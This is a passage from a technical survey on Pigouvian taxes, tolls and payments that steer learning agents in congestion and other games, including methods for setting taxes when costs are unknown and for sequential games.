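Play itself converges under stronger assumptions about how agents adjust. The economist William Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, studied a road planner who sets prices without knowing drivers' preferences, and Sandholm (2004), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extended the approach to many other externalities. (The Sandholm who wrote with Anagnostides is the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm.)

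The model has a very large population. Each agent's payoff from action $i$ is a common part $F_i(x)$, which depends on the shares $x$ of the population that use each action, plus a private part that depends only on the agent's own taste for the action. The planner knows the common part and observes the shares, but knows nothing about tastes. It charges everyone who uses action $i$

$$P_i(x)=-\sum_jx_j\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

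the harm that one more user of $i$ would do at the current shares, and updates the price as the shares change.

An agent's payoff after the price is then the rate at which total welfare would rise if more agents of its type used that action. As agents switch, welfare changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\sum_{\text{types}}\sum_i(\text{payoff of action }i\text{ after the price})\times(\text{growth in its use}).$$

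This sum is positive if, on balance, users move from actions with lower payoffs to actions with higher ones. Sandholm's main assumption about behaviour is that this holds whenever the population is moving. He also assumes that the population comes to rest only at an equilibrium. Many adjustment rules meet both conditions, and under all of them welfare rises until play settles among the Nash equilibria of the taxed game.

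If the total common payoff $\sum_ix_iF_i(x)$ is concave, all these equilibria are optimal, so the population reaches the optimum from any starting point. Sandholm verifies concavity for models of road traffic, computer networks and pollution. Concavity is sufficient but not necessary, since the argument works whenever the taxed game has a single connected set of equilibria.

The price can make agents' choices converge as well as correct their incentives. In one of Sandholm's examples, commuters choose both a route and a departure time. Early drivers delay late ones but are not delayed by them. Because of this asymmetry, the untaxed game has no potential function, and the drivers' choices are not guaranteed to converge. The price makes welfare a potential function for the game, so the choices converge.

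Unlike a fixed toll, a price that follows current play doesn't require the planner to know the optimum, and it needs no revision when preferences change or new agents arrive. Lahkar and Ramani (2021), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Pollution Control in Competitive Markets*, apply this kind of price to polluting firms whose costs the planner does not know.

Concavity usually fails when agents benefit one another. In the large stag hunt described earlier, if 30% of the population starts out hunting stag, those hunters earn 2.4 even with the subsidy. They would get 3 from hunting hare, so they gradually switch. Average welfare rises throughout the switch, from 2.46 to 3, but it would be 4 at the optimum, where everyone hunts stag.

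### How occasional mistakes select an equilibrium

Agents that sometimes make mistakes can escape an inferior equilibrium. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) considers finitely many agents and allows positive externalities. In each round, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the option's taxed payoff and $\tau$ is the amount of noise. When $\tau$ is small, the agent nearly always picks the option with the highest taxed payoff. The price is the marginal-contribution tax with staying out as the baseline, so welfare is again a potential function.

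In the long run, the share of rounds the agents spend at joint action $a$ is proportional to $e^{W(a)/\tau}$. To see why, suppose two joint actions differ only in one agent's choice. When that agent reconsiders, the odds that it picks one option over the other are $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in its taxed payoff. The tax makes this difference equal to the difference in welfare. So if the long-run shares have the stated form, the agents move between the two joint actions equally often each way, and the shares stay constant. As $\tau$ falls to zero, the agents spend nearly all rounds at an optimum, with equal shares at each if there are several.

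When agents sometimes make mistakes, the tax can change which equilibrium they play most often. In the two-agent stag hunt with noise of 0.5 and no tax, both agents hunt hare in 98% of rounds and both hunt stag in 2%. With the tax, both hunt stag in 98% of rounds.

But if the agents start at mutual hare, they may take a long time to leave it, because one of them first has to make a mistake that lowers its own payoff. The table shows the average time to leave with the tax.

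| Noise $\tau$ | Long-run share of rounds at mutual stag | Average rounds to reach it from mutual hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 810 |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 326,000 |

Less noise improves the long-run outcome, but agents take much longer to reach it. Sandholm acknowledges that this time can also grow exponentially with the number of agents, which makes such long-run predictions less convincing for large populations. The problem is smaller if agents interact mainly with neighbours, because a few agents that switch to the better action can spread it.

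### Large learning steps

Welfare rises continuously in Sandholm's large-population model because the agents adjust continuously. Real learners adjust in discrete steps and can overshoot the optimum if the steps are too large. Again assuming concavity, Sandholm proves that for any adjustment rule he allows, small enough steps bring play as close to the optimum as desired and keep it there, but the theorem doesn't cover larger steps.

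A toll can make overshooting more likely, as a calculation for Pigou's two roads shows. Suppose that after each round we multiply the share of drivers on each road by $e^{-\eta\,\text{cost}}$ and then rescale the shares to sum to 1. This is Hedge with learning rate $\eta$, applied to a population. The table shows the outcome for $\eta=6$ when both roads start with some drivers.

| Toll on the narrow road | Total cost of the narrow road | Long-run share on the narrow road | Average delay |
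|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal-cost toll $x$ | $2x$ | 0.93 and 0.07 in alternate rounds | 0.93 |
| Fixed toll 1/2 | $x+1/2$ | 1/2 | 0.75 |

With the marginal-cost toll, almost any starting point other than an equal split leads to the alternating pattern. When most drivers are on the narrow road, its taxed cost is so high that nearly all of them leave. In the next round its taxed cost is close to zero, so they all come back. The average share of drivers on the narrow road is exactly 1/2, which is the optimal share, but the average delay is almost as long as with no toll.

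The same calculation gives a general rule for two roads. If the cost difference between the roads grows at rate $S$ as drivers move from one to the other, each round multiplies a small deviation from an equilibrium share $x$ by $1-\eta S\,x(1-x)$. Drivers return to the equilibrium only if $\eta S\,x(1-x)$ is below 2. For a delay proportional to $u^d$, the marginal-cost toll multiplies $S$ by $d+1$, so at the same split the largest safe learning rate falls to $1/(d+1)$ of its untaxed value. This is a half for linear delays and a fifth for $d=4$.

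The toll can increase the average delay even when the untaxed equilibrium is already optimal. Suppose the delay on each of two identical roads equals the share of drivers on it. With $\eta=3$ and no toll, the drivers settle on an equal split, with an average delay of 0.5. The marginal-cost toll leaves this equilibrium unchanged but doubles the rate at which each road's cost to a driver rises with its share of drivers. As a result, the drivers end up alternating between uneven splits, with an average delay of 0.87.

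Learners can behave even more erratically in untaxed congestion games. In 2017, Gerasimos Palaiopanos, Ioannis Panageas and Georgios Piliouras proved that an exponential learning rule with a constant step size can cycle or become chaotic in games with only two agents and two actions, while a closely related linear rule converges. In 2020, Thiparat Chotibut and colleagues found that increasing the total traffic on two roads eventually destabilises such learners, and makes them chaotic if the equilibrium splits traffic unequally between the roads. A toll may also cause chaos by steepening the costs that agents respond to, but this is an inference from the formula above, not a published theorem.

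This is consistent with the welfare bounds, because the alternating drivers have regret. On Pigou's roads with the marginal-cost toll, their delay and toll add up to 1.37 on average, compared with 1 for a driver that always took the same road. A designer who controls the learning rate can lower it when introducing the toll. A designer who doesn't may prefer a fixed toll, which doesn't add to the slope, but setting that toll requires knowing the optimal load.

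### Steering by payments

A planner can also choose which equilibrium to steer agents toward. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, consider a planner who observes play in every round and can pay the agents but cannot tax them. The planner knows the game and an upper limit on each agent's regret, but not which learning algorithms the agents use. The planner aims to make play converge to the chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round falls to zero.

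A fixed total budget, however large, is not guaranteed to work if we assume only that the agents are no-regret learners. Suppose two agents can coordinate on A or B, and the planner wants B, which is better. The agents could play A in every round where the payments on offer leave A an equilibrium. In any other round, some joint action must entitle them to more than 1/2 in payments, and they could play that one. With a budget of $B$, this can happen at most $2B$ times before the money is gone, and the agents then play A forever. They have regret from only a limited number of rounds, which the no-regret assumption allows.

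A total payment that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is enough. Rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the target is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Zhang and colleagues adapt the promises of Monderer and Tennenholtz by adding a small bonus $\alpha$ for compliance. An agent that plays its part of the target receives $\alpha$ if all the others do too, and $1+\alpha$ if any of them does not.

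Playing the target is then better for each agent by at least $\alpha$, whatever the others do, because the target is an equilibrium and the extra payment of 1 covers anything the agent could lose by playing it when someone else deviates.

Every deviation therefore adds at least $\alpha$ to an agent's regret. If $R(T)$ is the limit on each agent's regret, measured relative to the range of its rewards and payments together, let

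$$\varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T}.$$

The factor of 4 allows for the wider range that the payments create. The share of rounds with a deviation is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$, and the average payment to an agent is at most $\alpha+\varepsilon/\alpha$. A larger bonus costs more in rounds when everyone complies, but it makes deviations rarer. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt\varepsilon$, which limits the average payment to $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the share of rounds with a deviation to $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

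When regret grows like $\sqrt T$, these bounds shrink like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. For two agents with $R(T)=\sqrt T$, the bound still allows each agent to pay an average of up to 0.18 per round over a million rounds, or about 179,000 in total.

The scheme also requires the planner to see enough of each agent's behaviour. In games with several moves, the planner may see only the moves the agents make, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues construct a stag hunt for many players in which the planner can reward a lone stag hunter only in a rare situation, so it must promise a very large payment there. They prove that no fixed cap on payments per round works for all such games. If the cap may grow like $T^{1/8}$, steering is still possible, but the bound on the average payment shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$.

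### Combining a tax with steering

The average steering payment can fall to zero only if the target is already an equilibrium. Otherwise, some agent could gain by leaving the target, and the planner would have to keep paying it to stay. A marginal-contribution tax makes any social optimum an equilibrium, and steering payments can then lead agents to it.

Some games need both. Suppose two agents each earn 4 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Without a tax, defection is dominant. The table shows the effect of the marginal-contribution tax, with cooperation as the baseline.

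| Joint action | Untaxed rewards | Social welfare | Taxed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| One defects, the other cooperates | 5 and 0 | 5 | 1 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 1 |

Under the tax, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because an agent that switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. The planner can pay $\alpha$ to each agent when both cooperate and $1+\alpha$ to a lone cooperator, which makes cooperation better than defection by at least $\alpha$, whatever the other agent does.

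Suppose each agent's average regret, including taxes and payments, is 0.01, and the planner sets $\alpha=0.1$. Each agent then defects in at most 10% of rounds, so average welfare is at least 7.4 out of a possible 8. The average payment to each agent is at most 0.2, and it falls to zero if regret vanishes and the planner lowers $\alpha$ accordingly. Without the tax, each agent would gain 1 by defecting from mutual cooperation, so the planner would have to pay the two agents a total of 2 in every round it wanted them to cooperate.

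The same argument works for any finite game. With both the tax and the payments, the average welfare of no-regret learners approaches the optimum, even if the taxed game has other, much worse equilibria. However, with $n$ agents, the payment promised to an agent that complies while others deviate may have to be up to $n$ times as large as in an untaxed game. This is because, if the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, one agent's switch can change welfare, and hence its own taxed reward, by as much as $n$.

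This combination requires the planner to know the optimum. A planner who knows it and can levy any charge could more simply fine each agent that departs from its part of the optimum, setting the fine higher than anything the agent could gain by departing. Compliance is then a dominant strategy, and the planner pays the agents nothing. Steering is more useful when the Pigovian tax is already in place and the planner cannot add further fines.

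Zhang and colleagues also describe an online version for a planner who knows the game but has not yet computed the best equilibrium. This version computes the equilibrium while steering the agents towards it, and all its error bounds shrink like $T^{-1/6}$. The planner has to send agents recommended actions as well as payments. Recommendations are also necessary for targets in which agents randomise, because payments that vanish on average cannot always steer agents to such targets. Under a marginal-contribution tax, the planner can avoid randomised targets, since some joint action without randomisation always achieves the highest welfare.

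Later work studies planners who know less about the agents. In 2024, Jiawei Huang and colleagues studied planners who are unsure how the agents learn. These planners base their payments on the whole history of play, because the agents' past responses carry information about their learning rules. In 2025, Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues showed that a planner who does not know the rewards of no-regret agents can estimate them from how the agents respond to payments, then use those estimates to steer the agents.

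## Setting the tax when the planner does not know the costs

Fixed tolls, targeted promises and steering payments all require the planner to know the optimum. Without that knowledge, the problem is circular, because the right tax equals the harm that actions do at the optimum, but agents reach the optimum only once that tax is in place. The planner therefore has to set the tax before it has observed that harm.

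On Pigou's two roads, everyone takes the narrow road when there is no toll, and an extra driver there delays the others by a total of 1. If the planner charges 1, the narrow road empties. An extra driver there would now delay no one, so the planner removes the toll and everyone comes back. The correct toll is 1/2, the total delay an extra driver causes when traffic splits evenly. The planner never tries it because all the drivers are always on the same road.

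The marginal-cost toll avoids this problem by varying with the load, but its formula contains the slope of the cost curve, which a planner can't learn from one day's traffic data. If 600 cars take 20 minutes each, the planner still doesn't know how long 601 would take.

### Learning tolls from equilibria

Cui and colleagues study a planner who knows the road network and how many drivers make each trip, but not the cost curves. In every round, the planner posts a toll, which may depend on the load, for each resource and waits for traffic to reach equilibrium. The planner then sees only the load and cost of each resource at that equilibrium. Cui and colleagues call this equilibrium feedback.

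Two equilibria close together are enough to estimate a slope. Suppose the planner charges 0.30 on Pigou's narrow road and sees a load of 0.70 and a delay of 0.70. It raises the toll to 0.31, and both fall to 0.69. The slope is therefore 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the marginal-cost toll at a load of 0.70 is 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. In general, if the loads on resource $f$ before and after a small change in the toll are $y_f$ and $y_f'$, the planner's estimate of the right toll at a nearby load $u$ is

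$$u\cdot\frac{c_f(y_f)-c_f(y_f')}{y_f-y_f'}.$$

The planner divides the range of possible loads into a fine grid and stores one estimate per grid point. It joins these estimates with straight lines to form a complete toll curve, which it posts in the next round. If an estimate would make the curve fall as load rises, the planner replaces it with the neighbouring value.

Suppose the planner knows that the wide road needs no toll and starts with a toll of $2x$ on the narrow road, which is too high. The load on the narrow road is then 1/3. The planner measures the slope there and corrects the toll at that load from 2/3 to 1/3. The new toll curve runs from zero through this point and up to 2 at full load, and this lower toll attracts more drivers to the narrow road. If we ignore the grid, the load in successive rounds is 0.333, 0.429, 0.467 and 0.484, approaching the optimum of 1/2. Each correction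 moves traffic to a load where the planner's next measurement is more useful.

### When a small change moves everyone or no one

The estimate requires a small change in the toll to cause a small change in load, but sometimes it causes a large one. For example, if one road always takes 1 hour and another always takes 0.99 hours, everyone uses the faster road, and a toll on it equivalent to 0.02 hours makes everyone switch to the other.

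To prevent such jumps, the planner adds to every toll a small charge proportional to the load. With a charge of 0.1 times the load on each road, 45% of drivers use the slower road, and the toll of 0.02 raises this only to 55%. The added charge makes the potential function strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Each set of tolls then has only one set of equilibrium loads, which changes gradually as the tolls change. The added charge also distorts the tolls slightly, so the planner has to keep it small.

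At other times, a small change in the tax does not change any driver's route. If a road is ten minutes faster than the alternative, an extra charge worth one minute leaves its load unchanged. The planner then needs an exploratory tax that makes some drivers indifferent between the two.

The planner can easily make traffic move if some drivers in a group use the road and others in the same group avoid it. These drivers are indifferent between their options, so any change in the toll moves some of them. If the drivers in each group either all use the road or all avoid it, the planner picks a group, raises tolls on the roads that group uses and lowers them on the roads it avoids. The planner does this only for roads whose right toll it doesn't yet know, and keeps each toll between the estimates for neighbouring loads. Once some group is indifferent between a road it uses and one it avoids, a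 further small change in tolls makes traffic move.

If no one would change route even under the most extreme tolls within these limits, the planner stops. It may still not know the true marginal-cost tolls exactly, but they lie approximately within the limits, so the current loads are close to an equilibrium under those tolls. Such an equilibrium minimises social cost, by the traffic theorem. The planner can therefore finish without learning any cost curve in full. In experiments on variants of Pigou's roads, Cui and colleagues found that the learned tolls were accurate near the final equilibrium but not at other loads.

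### How many rounds this takes

Let $F$ be the number of resources and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the final social cost may exceed the optimum, with the population and the highest cost of any resource both scaled to 1. Let $\beta$ limit how sharply the cost curves bend, so that the slopes of a curve at loads $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $\beta|u-v|$. Cui and colleagues prove that the planner needs at most on the order of

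$$\frac{\beta F^2}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, each with one or two sets of tolls. The theorem assumes that costs and marginal-cost tolls never fall as load rises. The planner must also know a valid $\beta$, which has to be at least as high as the right toll at full load. Any valid value of 2 or more meets this condition.

The bound follows from counting grid points. For a working accuracy $\varepsilon'$, each of the $F$ resources has about $2\beta/\varepsilon'$ points, and every round that doesn't end the search settles at least one point. The search therefore ends within $2F\beta/\varepsilon'$ rounds. Errors add up across resources, so the final social cost can exceed the optimum by up to $6F\varepsilon'$. Setting $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon/(6F)$ keeps this excess within $\varepsilon$ and gives a bound of $12\beta F^2/\varepsilon$ rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the number of routes, which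 can grow exponentially with the number of roads.

Cui and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no method can improve on this order. Approximating a curve of this kind to within $\varepsilon/F$ takes about $\beta F/\varepsilon$ measurements, and there are $F$ curves. A planner who needs accurate tolls only near the final equilibrium might manage with fewer measurements.

For two roads with $\beta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 9,600 rounds, or up to 19,200 equilibria. If traffic took a day to settle after each change, the process could take more than 50 years. The experiments on Pigou's roads converged quickly, so the worst case may be far from typical. But the bound limits only the number of rounds, and the planner could impose heavy delays on drivers while it explores.

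Noise is a bigger obstacle, because the theorem assumes exact observations. In the same example, the proof uses a toll change of about 5 trillionths of the highest possible cost. A deterministic simulator might detect the effect of such a change, but a traffic counter could not. With noisy observations, the planner would need larger changes or repeated measurements.

### A tax that moves slowly towards the externality

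Maheshwari and colleagues avoid waiting for equilibrium by letting the tax and the agents adjust together. In round $k$, let $x_k$ be the agents' actions, such as quantities of output, and $p_k$ the tax on each agent per unit of its action. The two update rules are

$$x_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,x_k+\gamma_k\,f(x_k,p_k),$$

$$p_{k+1}=(1-\delta_k)\,p_k+\delta_k\,e(x_k).$$

Here $f$ is the agents' learning rule, which could be a best response to the others' current actions or a step along the gradient of each agent's own taxed cost. The step sizes $\gamma_k$ and $\delta_k$ lie between 0 and 1. The externality of agent $i$ is $e_i=\partial C/\partial x_i-\partial c_i/\partial x_i$. The planner moves each tax part of the way towards the externality at current play and doesn't need to know the learning rule. For very large populations, the planner updates the tax on each action in the same way.

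The planner at the start of this section used $\delta_k=1$, replacing the whole toll every round. If drivers on Pigou's roads always reach equilibrium between updates, each update multiplies the toll's distance from 1/2 by $1-2\delta_k$. Starting from 0, the toll alternates between 0 and 1 forever with $\delta_k=1$, but climbs to about 0.45 in ten rounds with $\delta_k=0.1$.

A tax that changes little from one round to the next also avoids the overshooting that the marginal-cost toll can cause, because it has nearly the same effect on learners as a fixed toll. But the planner doesn't need to find the optimum in advance to set it.

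### Why any resting point is optimal

Suppose the actions $x$ and taxes $p$ have stopped changing. Maheshwari and colleagues consider only learning rules that come to rest at Nash equilibria, so $x$ is an equilibrium of the taxed game. No agent can then lower its taxed cost by moving slightly from $x_i$ towards any other permitted action $y_i$, which means that

$$\Big(\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_i}(x)+p_i\Big)(y_i-x_i)\ge 0.$$

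Since the taxes have also stopped changing, $p_i=e_i(x)$, and the bracket equals the marginal social cost $\partial C/\partial x_i$. Summing over agents gives

$$\sum_i\frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(y_i-x_i)\ge 0\quad\text{for every permitted }y.$$

So no small change in the actions lowers the social cost to first order. If the social cost is convex, $x$ minimizes it.

A resting point exists if each agent's actions lie in a closed, bounded interval and the equilibrium varies continuously with the tax. If social cost is also strictly convex, there is only one resting point, because the optimum is unique and the tax at any resting point equals the externality at that optimum.

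### What convergence requires

This proof doesn't show that the tax and the agents ever come to rest. For that, Maheshwari and colleagues require several conditions:

- For every fixed tax, the agents have exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it is Lipschitz in the tax, meaning that a small change in the tax moves it by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The social cost is strictly convex in the agents' actions and varies smoothly with them.
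- If the planner froze the tax, the learning rule would lead the agents to the equilibrium from any starting point.
- Both step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that neither process stalls, and the ratio $\delta_k/\gamma_k$ falls to zero. For example, $\gamma_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\delta_k=k^{-0.9}$ satisfy this condition. After 10,000 rounds the agents' step size is then about 16 times the planner's.
- Actions and taxes stay bounded, and the tax would settle at the right value if the agents were always at equilibrium.

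The last condition depends on the game. Maheshwari and colleagues verify it from any starting point for games in which agent $i$'s cost is

$$\frac12 q_ix_i^2+\alpha x_i\sum_jA_{ij}x_j,$$

where $q_i$ and $\alpha$ are positive and $A_{ij}$ measures agent $j$'s influence on agent $i$. They require the matrix with the $q_i$ on its diagonal and $\alpha A_{ij}$ elsewhere to be symmetric and positive definite, which roughly means that the agents influence one another equally in both directions and not too strongly.

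However, the social cost in this result is $\frac12\sum_i(x_i-\zeta_i)^2$, where $\zeta_i$ is the planner's target for agent $i$. It isn't the sum of the agents' costs, and the planner already knows the optimum. When agents are at equilibrium, the update raises an agent's tax while its action is above the target and lowers the tax while its action is below. An appendix extends the result to a broader class of social costs.

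For road networks, where the social cost is total travel time, the theorem guarantees only local convergence. The tolls must start close enough to the right values, and the step sizes must be small enough. At the optimal tolls, drivers must also be using every route with the lowest total cost for their trip, which ensures that traffic on each road responds smoothly to small toll changes. The theorem does not cover tolls that start farther away, though on Pigou's roads the toll converges from any start if it changes slowly enough.

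*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also covers Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. A later section covers adaptive incentives in linear-quadratic games that unfold over time.

The method solves the circular problem, but the planner still needs to know the slopes of the cost functions. On a road, the planner must know how much one more driver would add to the delay at the current load. Some applications require less information. If each household's private cost depends only on its own electricity use, that cost cancels out of the externality, and the planner needs to know only the marginal cost to the grid of the household's use.

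### Why gradient descent on the tax can fail

An obvious alternative is to treat the tax as a set of adjustable parameters, estimate how social cost at equilibrium would respond to each one, and step in the direction that lowers it. Maheshwari and colleagues give a simple counterexample with two identical roads, each with a delay equal to its share of the drivers. Let $d$ be the toll on road 1 minus the toll on road 2. At equilibrium, the share of drivers on road 1 is $(1-d)/2$, kept between 0 and 1, and the social cost is

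$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{1+d^2}{2} & \text{if } |d|\le 1,\\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The optimum is an equal split, with $d=0$ and a social cost of 1/2. But if the tolls start at 2 and 0, everyone uses road 2, and a slightly smaller difference between the tolls would still leave everyone there. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, so gradient descent never changes the tolls, even though the social cost is twice the minimum.

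The externality update doesn't get stuck. Road 1 is empty and has an externality of 0, while road 2 is full and has an externality of 1. The planner therefore lowers the first toll and raises the second. With $\delta_k=0.1$, the difference between the tolls falls below 1 after four updates, and drivers start to return to road 1. Both tolls eventually settle at 1/2.

Gradient descent reaches the optimum in this example if the tolls start less than 1 apart and the steps are small. In other games, it fails even from the natural starting point of no tolls. Suppose the wide road in Pigou's example takes 1.5 hours instead of 1. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road and needs 1 hour. At the optimum, only 75% of drivers take it, and the average delay is 0.9375 hours. A toll below 0.5 on the narrow road doesn't change anyone's route, so the gradient at zero is zero and the planner never introduces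 a toll. The externality of the narrow road is 1 when everyone takes it, so the externality update raises the toll until drivers begin to leave, and the toll settles at the correct value of 0.75.

Earlier papers avoided such cases by assuming that the equilibrium social cost is convex in the tax, or that the equilibrium changes whenever the tax does. Both assumptions fail on the two identical roads. Gradient methods also usually need more information, because the planner has to estimate how a change in the tax would shift the equilibrium.

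### When the planner sees only total traffic

A planner can know all the cost curves and still be unable to compute the current externality, because the externality depends on who is using each road. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025), an unfinished working paper, studies drivers whose time differs in value. Delaying a driver with an urgent appointment does more harm than delaying one with time to spare, but a traffic counter counts each as one car. The planner knows each group's size and value of time, so it can calculate the optimum, but it sees only total traffic and must charge everyone on a road the same toll.

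In Fujishima's example, half the drivers value an hour at 1/2 and the other half at 3/2. The two roads are again identical, each with a delay equal to its share of the drivers. The social cost, which weights each driver's delay by that driver's value of time, is 0.5 if both groups split evenly between the roads and about 0.479 at the optimum. At the optimum, one road carries all the low-value drivers and a few high-value ones, and the other, less crowded road carries the remaining high-value drivers. Swapping the roads gives a second optimum.

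In the first case, the planner can see which drivers are on each road and always charges the exact externality at current play, as in Sandholm's scheme. At the even split, both roads have the same traffic, the same mix of drivers and the same toll, so no one has a reason to move and the split is an equilibrium. It isn't optimal, because it is a saddle point of social welfare, where some small changes in who takes which road raise welfare and others lower it. Sandholm's guarantee doesn't apply because welfare isn't concave when drivers value time differently.

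Fujishima models learning with replicator dynamics, in which drivers gradually move towards options that do better than their group's average. These dynamics lead to the even split only from starting points on a single curve, so a small disturbance would normally send traffic towards one of the optima instead. The planner still has no guarantee of reaching an optimum from every starting point.

Fujishima's own scheme uses less information. The planner picks one of the optima and sets each toll as if the road's current traffic had the mix of drivers it would have at that optimum. In the example, the average value of time at the chosen optimum is about 0.64 on the road with mostly low-value drivers and 1.5 on the other. If total traffic is evenly split, the tolls are 0.32 and 0.75, and this difference leads some drivers to switch roads. At the chosen optimum, the tolls are correct because the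 assumed mix matches the actual one.

Fujishima proves that this scheme leads to the chosen optimum under replicator dynamics when there are two groups and two separate roads, each with a delay equal to its load. Under these dynamics, a group that has abandoned a road never returns to it, so some of each group must start on each road. The result is unproved for larger networks or other learning rules. The scheme works in this case because the planner commits to one of two equally good outcomes, whereas a tax equal to the exact current externality is symmetric between them.

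### Deep Incentive Design

If the planner knows all the payoffs, it can also train a neural network to propose taxes. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train a single network for a family of games. The network takes a game's payoffs as input and outputs a tax for each agent in each joint action. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts the equilibrium of the taxed game. The planner's loss depends on this prediction, and training adjusts the first network using the gradient of the loss with respect to the taxes.

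This is a form of gradient descent on the tax, so it has to deal with equilibria that jump or aren't unique. Thoma and colleagues use correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because an agent may reconsider after learning the action the device has drawn for it. For either type, they select the most random equilibrium, the one with the highest entropy. They also allow agents to gain up to 0.01 by deviating. With this tolerance, the selected equilibrium is unique and has a derivative with respect to the payoffs almost everywhere.

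In one experiment, two agents each send a job to one of several machines. A typical job takes about 1 unit of time. Each agent wants its own job to finish early. The designer wants to reduce the makespan, which is the time at which the last machine finishes, without charging large taxes. The table shows the average change in makespan and, in brackets, the share of games in which the taxes did no harm.

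| Equilibrium | According to the prediction network | According to an exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) |
| Coarse correlated | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) |

The gains are much smaller when measured with the exact solver. For correlated equilibria, the taxes made the makespan worse in 43% of games. Writing about a different task, Thoma and colleagues suggest that the tax network may be exploiting errors in the prediction network, and they propose further training the prediction network on the games the tax network produces.

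The mathematical argument in the paper's main text shows that the selected equilibrium has usable gradients. It doesn't prove that the learned taxes improve welfare or come within any factor of the optimum. Even the exact figures describe only one equilibrium per game, and no-regret learners could reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with a longer makespan. The makespan also differs from the social cost used in earlier sections, because it depends only on when the last job finishes.

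### What the planner has to know and see

The four methods make different demands on the planner:

| Method | Known in advance | Observed during play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Network, number of drivers per trip, limit $\beta$ | Load and cost of each resource at equilibrium | Within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after on the order of $\beta F^2/\varepsilon$ rounds |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | No complete cost curves | Current actions and marginal costs | Any resting point is optimal; convergence is global for some quadratic games and local for road networks |
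| Fujishima | All costs, values of time and group sizes | Total traffic on each road | Convergence to the optimum for two groups on two roads |
| Thoma and colleagues | All payoffs | Nothing, since the planner predicts play | Average improvement in experiments, without a welfare guarantee |

None of these results covers a planner who must learn the slopes of the cost curves while the agents are still learning to play. Cui and colleagues leave the case of no-regret agents as an open problem, and Maheshwari and colleagues leave open how to estimate externalities from the agents' behaviour.

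Combining the two methods looks feasible in congestion games. The cost of a road depends only on its load, so each round gives the planner a point on the cost curve, even if traffic hasn't settled. Cui and colleagues note that their planner can use such observations. The planner could estimate slopes from these points and slowly move the tolls towards the externalities calculated from them. This is harder in general games, because an agent's externality depends on how its action affects everyone else's costs, and all the agents are changing their actions at once.

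## Sequential environments: the tax must price effects on the future

All the taxes discussed so far charge an agent only for the harm its action does in the same round. In a Markov game, such a tax misses the harm an action does by changing later states, and it can fail even when the game has only two periods.

### A two-period example

Two agents share a stock of fish. In period one, each agent either takes fish worth 3 or leaves them and earns 0. In period two, neither has a choice, and each receives 4, less 2 for each agent that took fish. There is no discounting.

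| Choices in period one | Rewards in period one | Rewards in period two | Untaxed totals | Social welfare | Totals if taking costs a tax of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 |
| One takes, the other leaves | 3 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 5 and 2 | 7 | 3 and 2 |
| Both take | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 1 |

Without a tax, taking is dominant. It earns an agent 5 instead of 4 if the other leaves, and 3 instead of 2 if the other takes. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma spread over two periods.

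Suppose the planner applies the marginal-contribution tax to each period separately. In period one, an agent's reward depends only on its own choice, so taking doesn't harm the other agent in that period and the tax is zero. In period two, nobody acts, so there is nothing to tax. Both agents therefore take in period one.

Taking harms the other agent by lowering its continuation value by 2, whatever that agent does. A tax of 2 on taking makes leaving dominant, because an agent's gain from taking becomes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which is also the change in social welfare.

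If the agents discount period two by $\gamma$, the right tax is $2\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.7$, each taker gains 3 now and reduces the two agents' combined future payoff by 2.8 after discounting, so taking is efficient. The tax is 1.4. After subtracting the tax and its own discounted future loss of 1.4, an agent gains 3 − 1.4 − 1.4 = 0.2 from taking, so both agents take.

A tax on current harm is enough if actions don't affect later states, for example if only the weather determines next year's stock. More generally, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Markov game has a potential function if the one-round game in every state has one and actions don't influence the next state.

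### Charging agents when the harm arrives

The simplest general solution is to pay each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards at every step. Agent $i$ then receives $W(s,a)=\sum_j r_j(s,a)$ in total at each step, so its discounted return equals social welfare.

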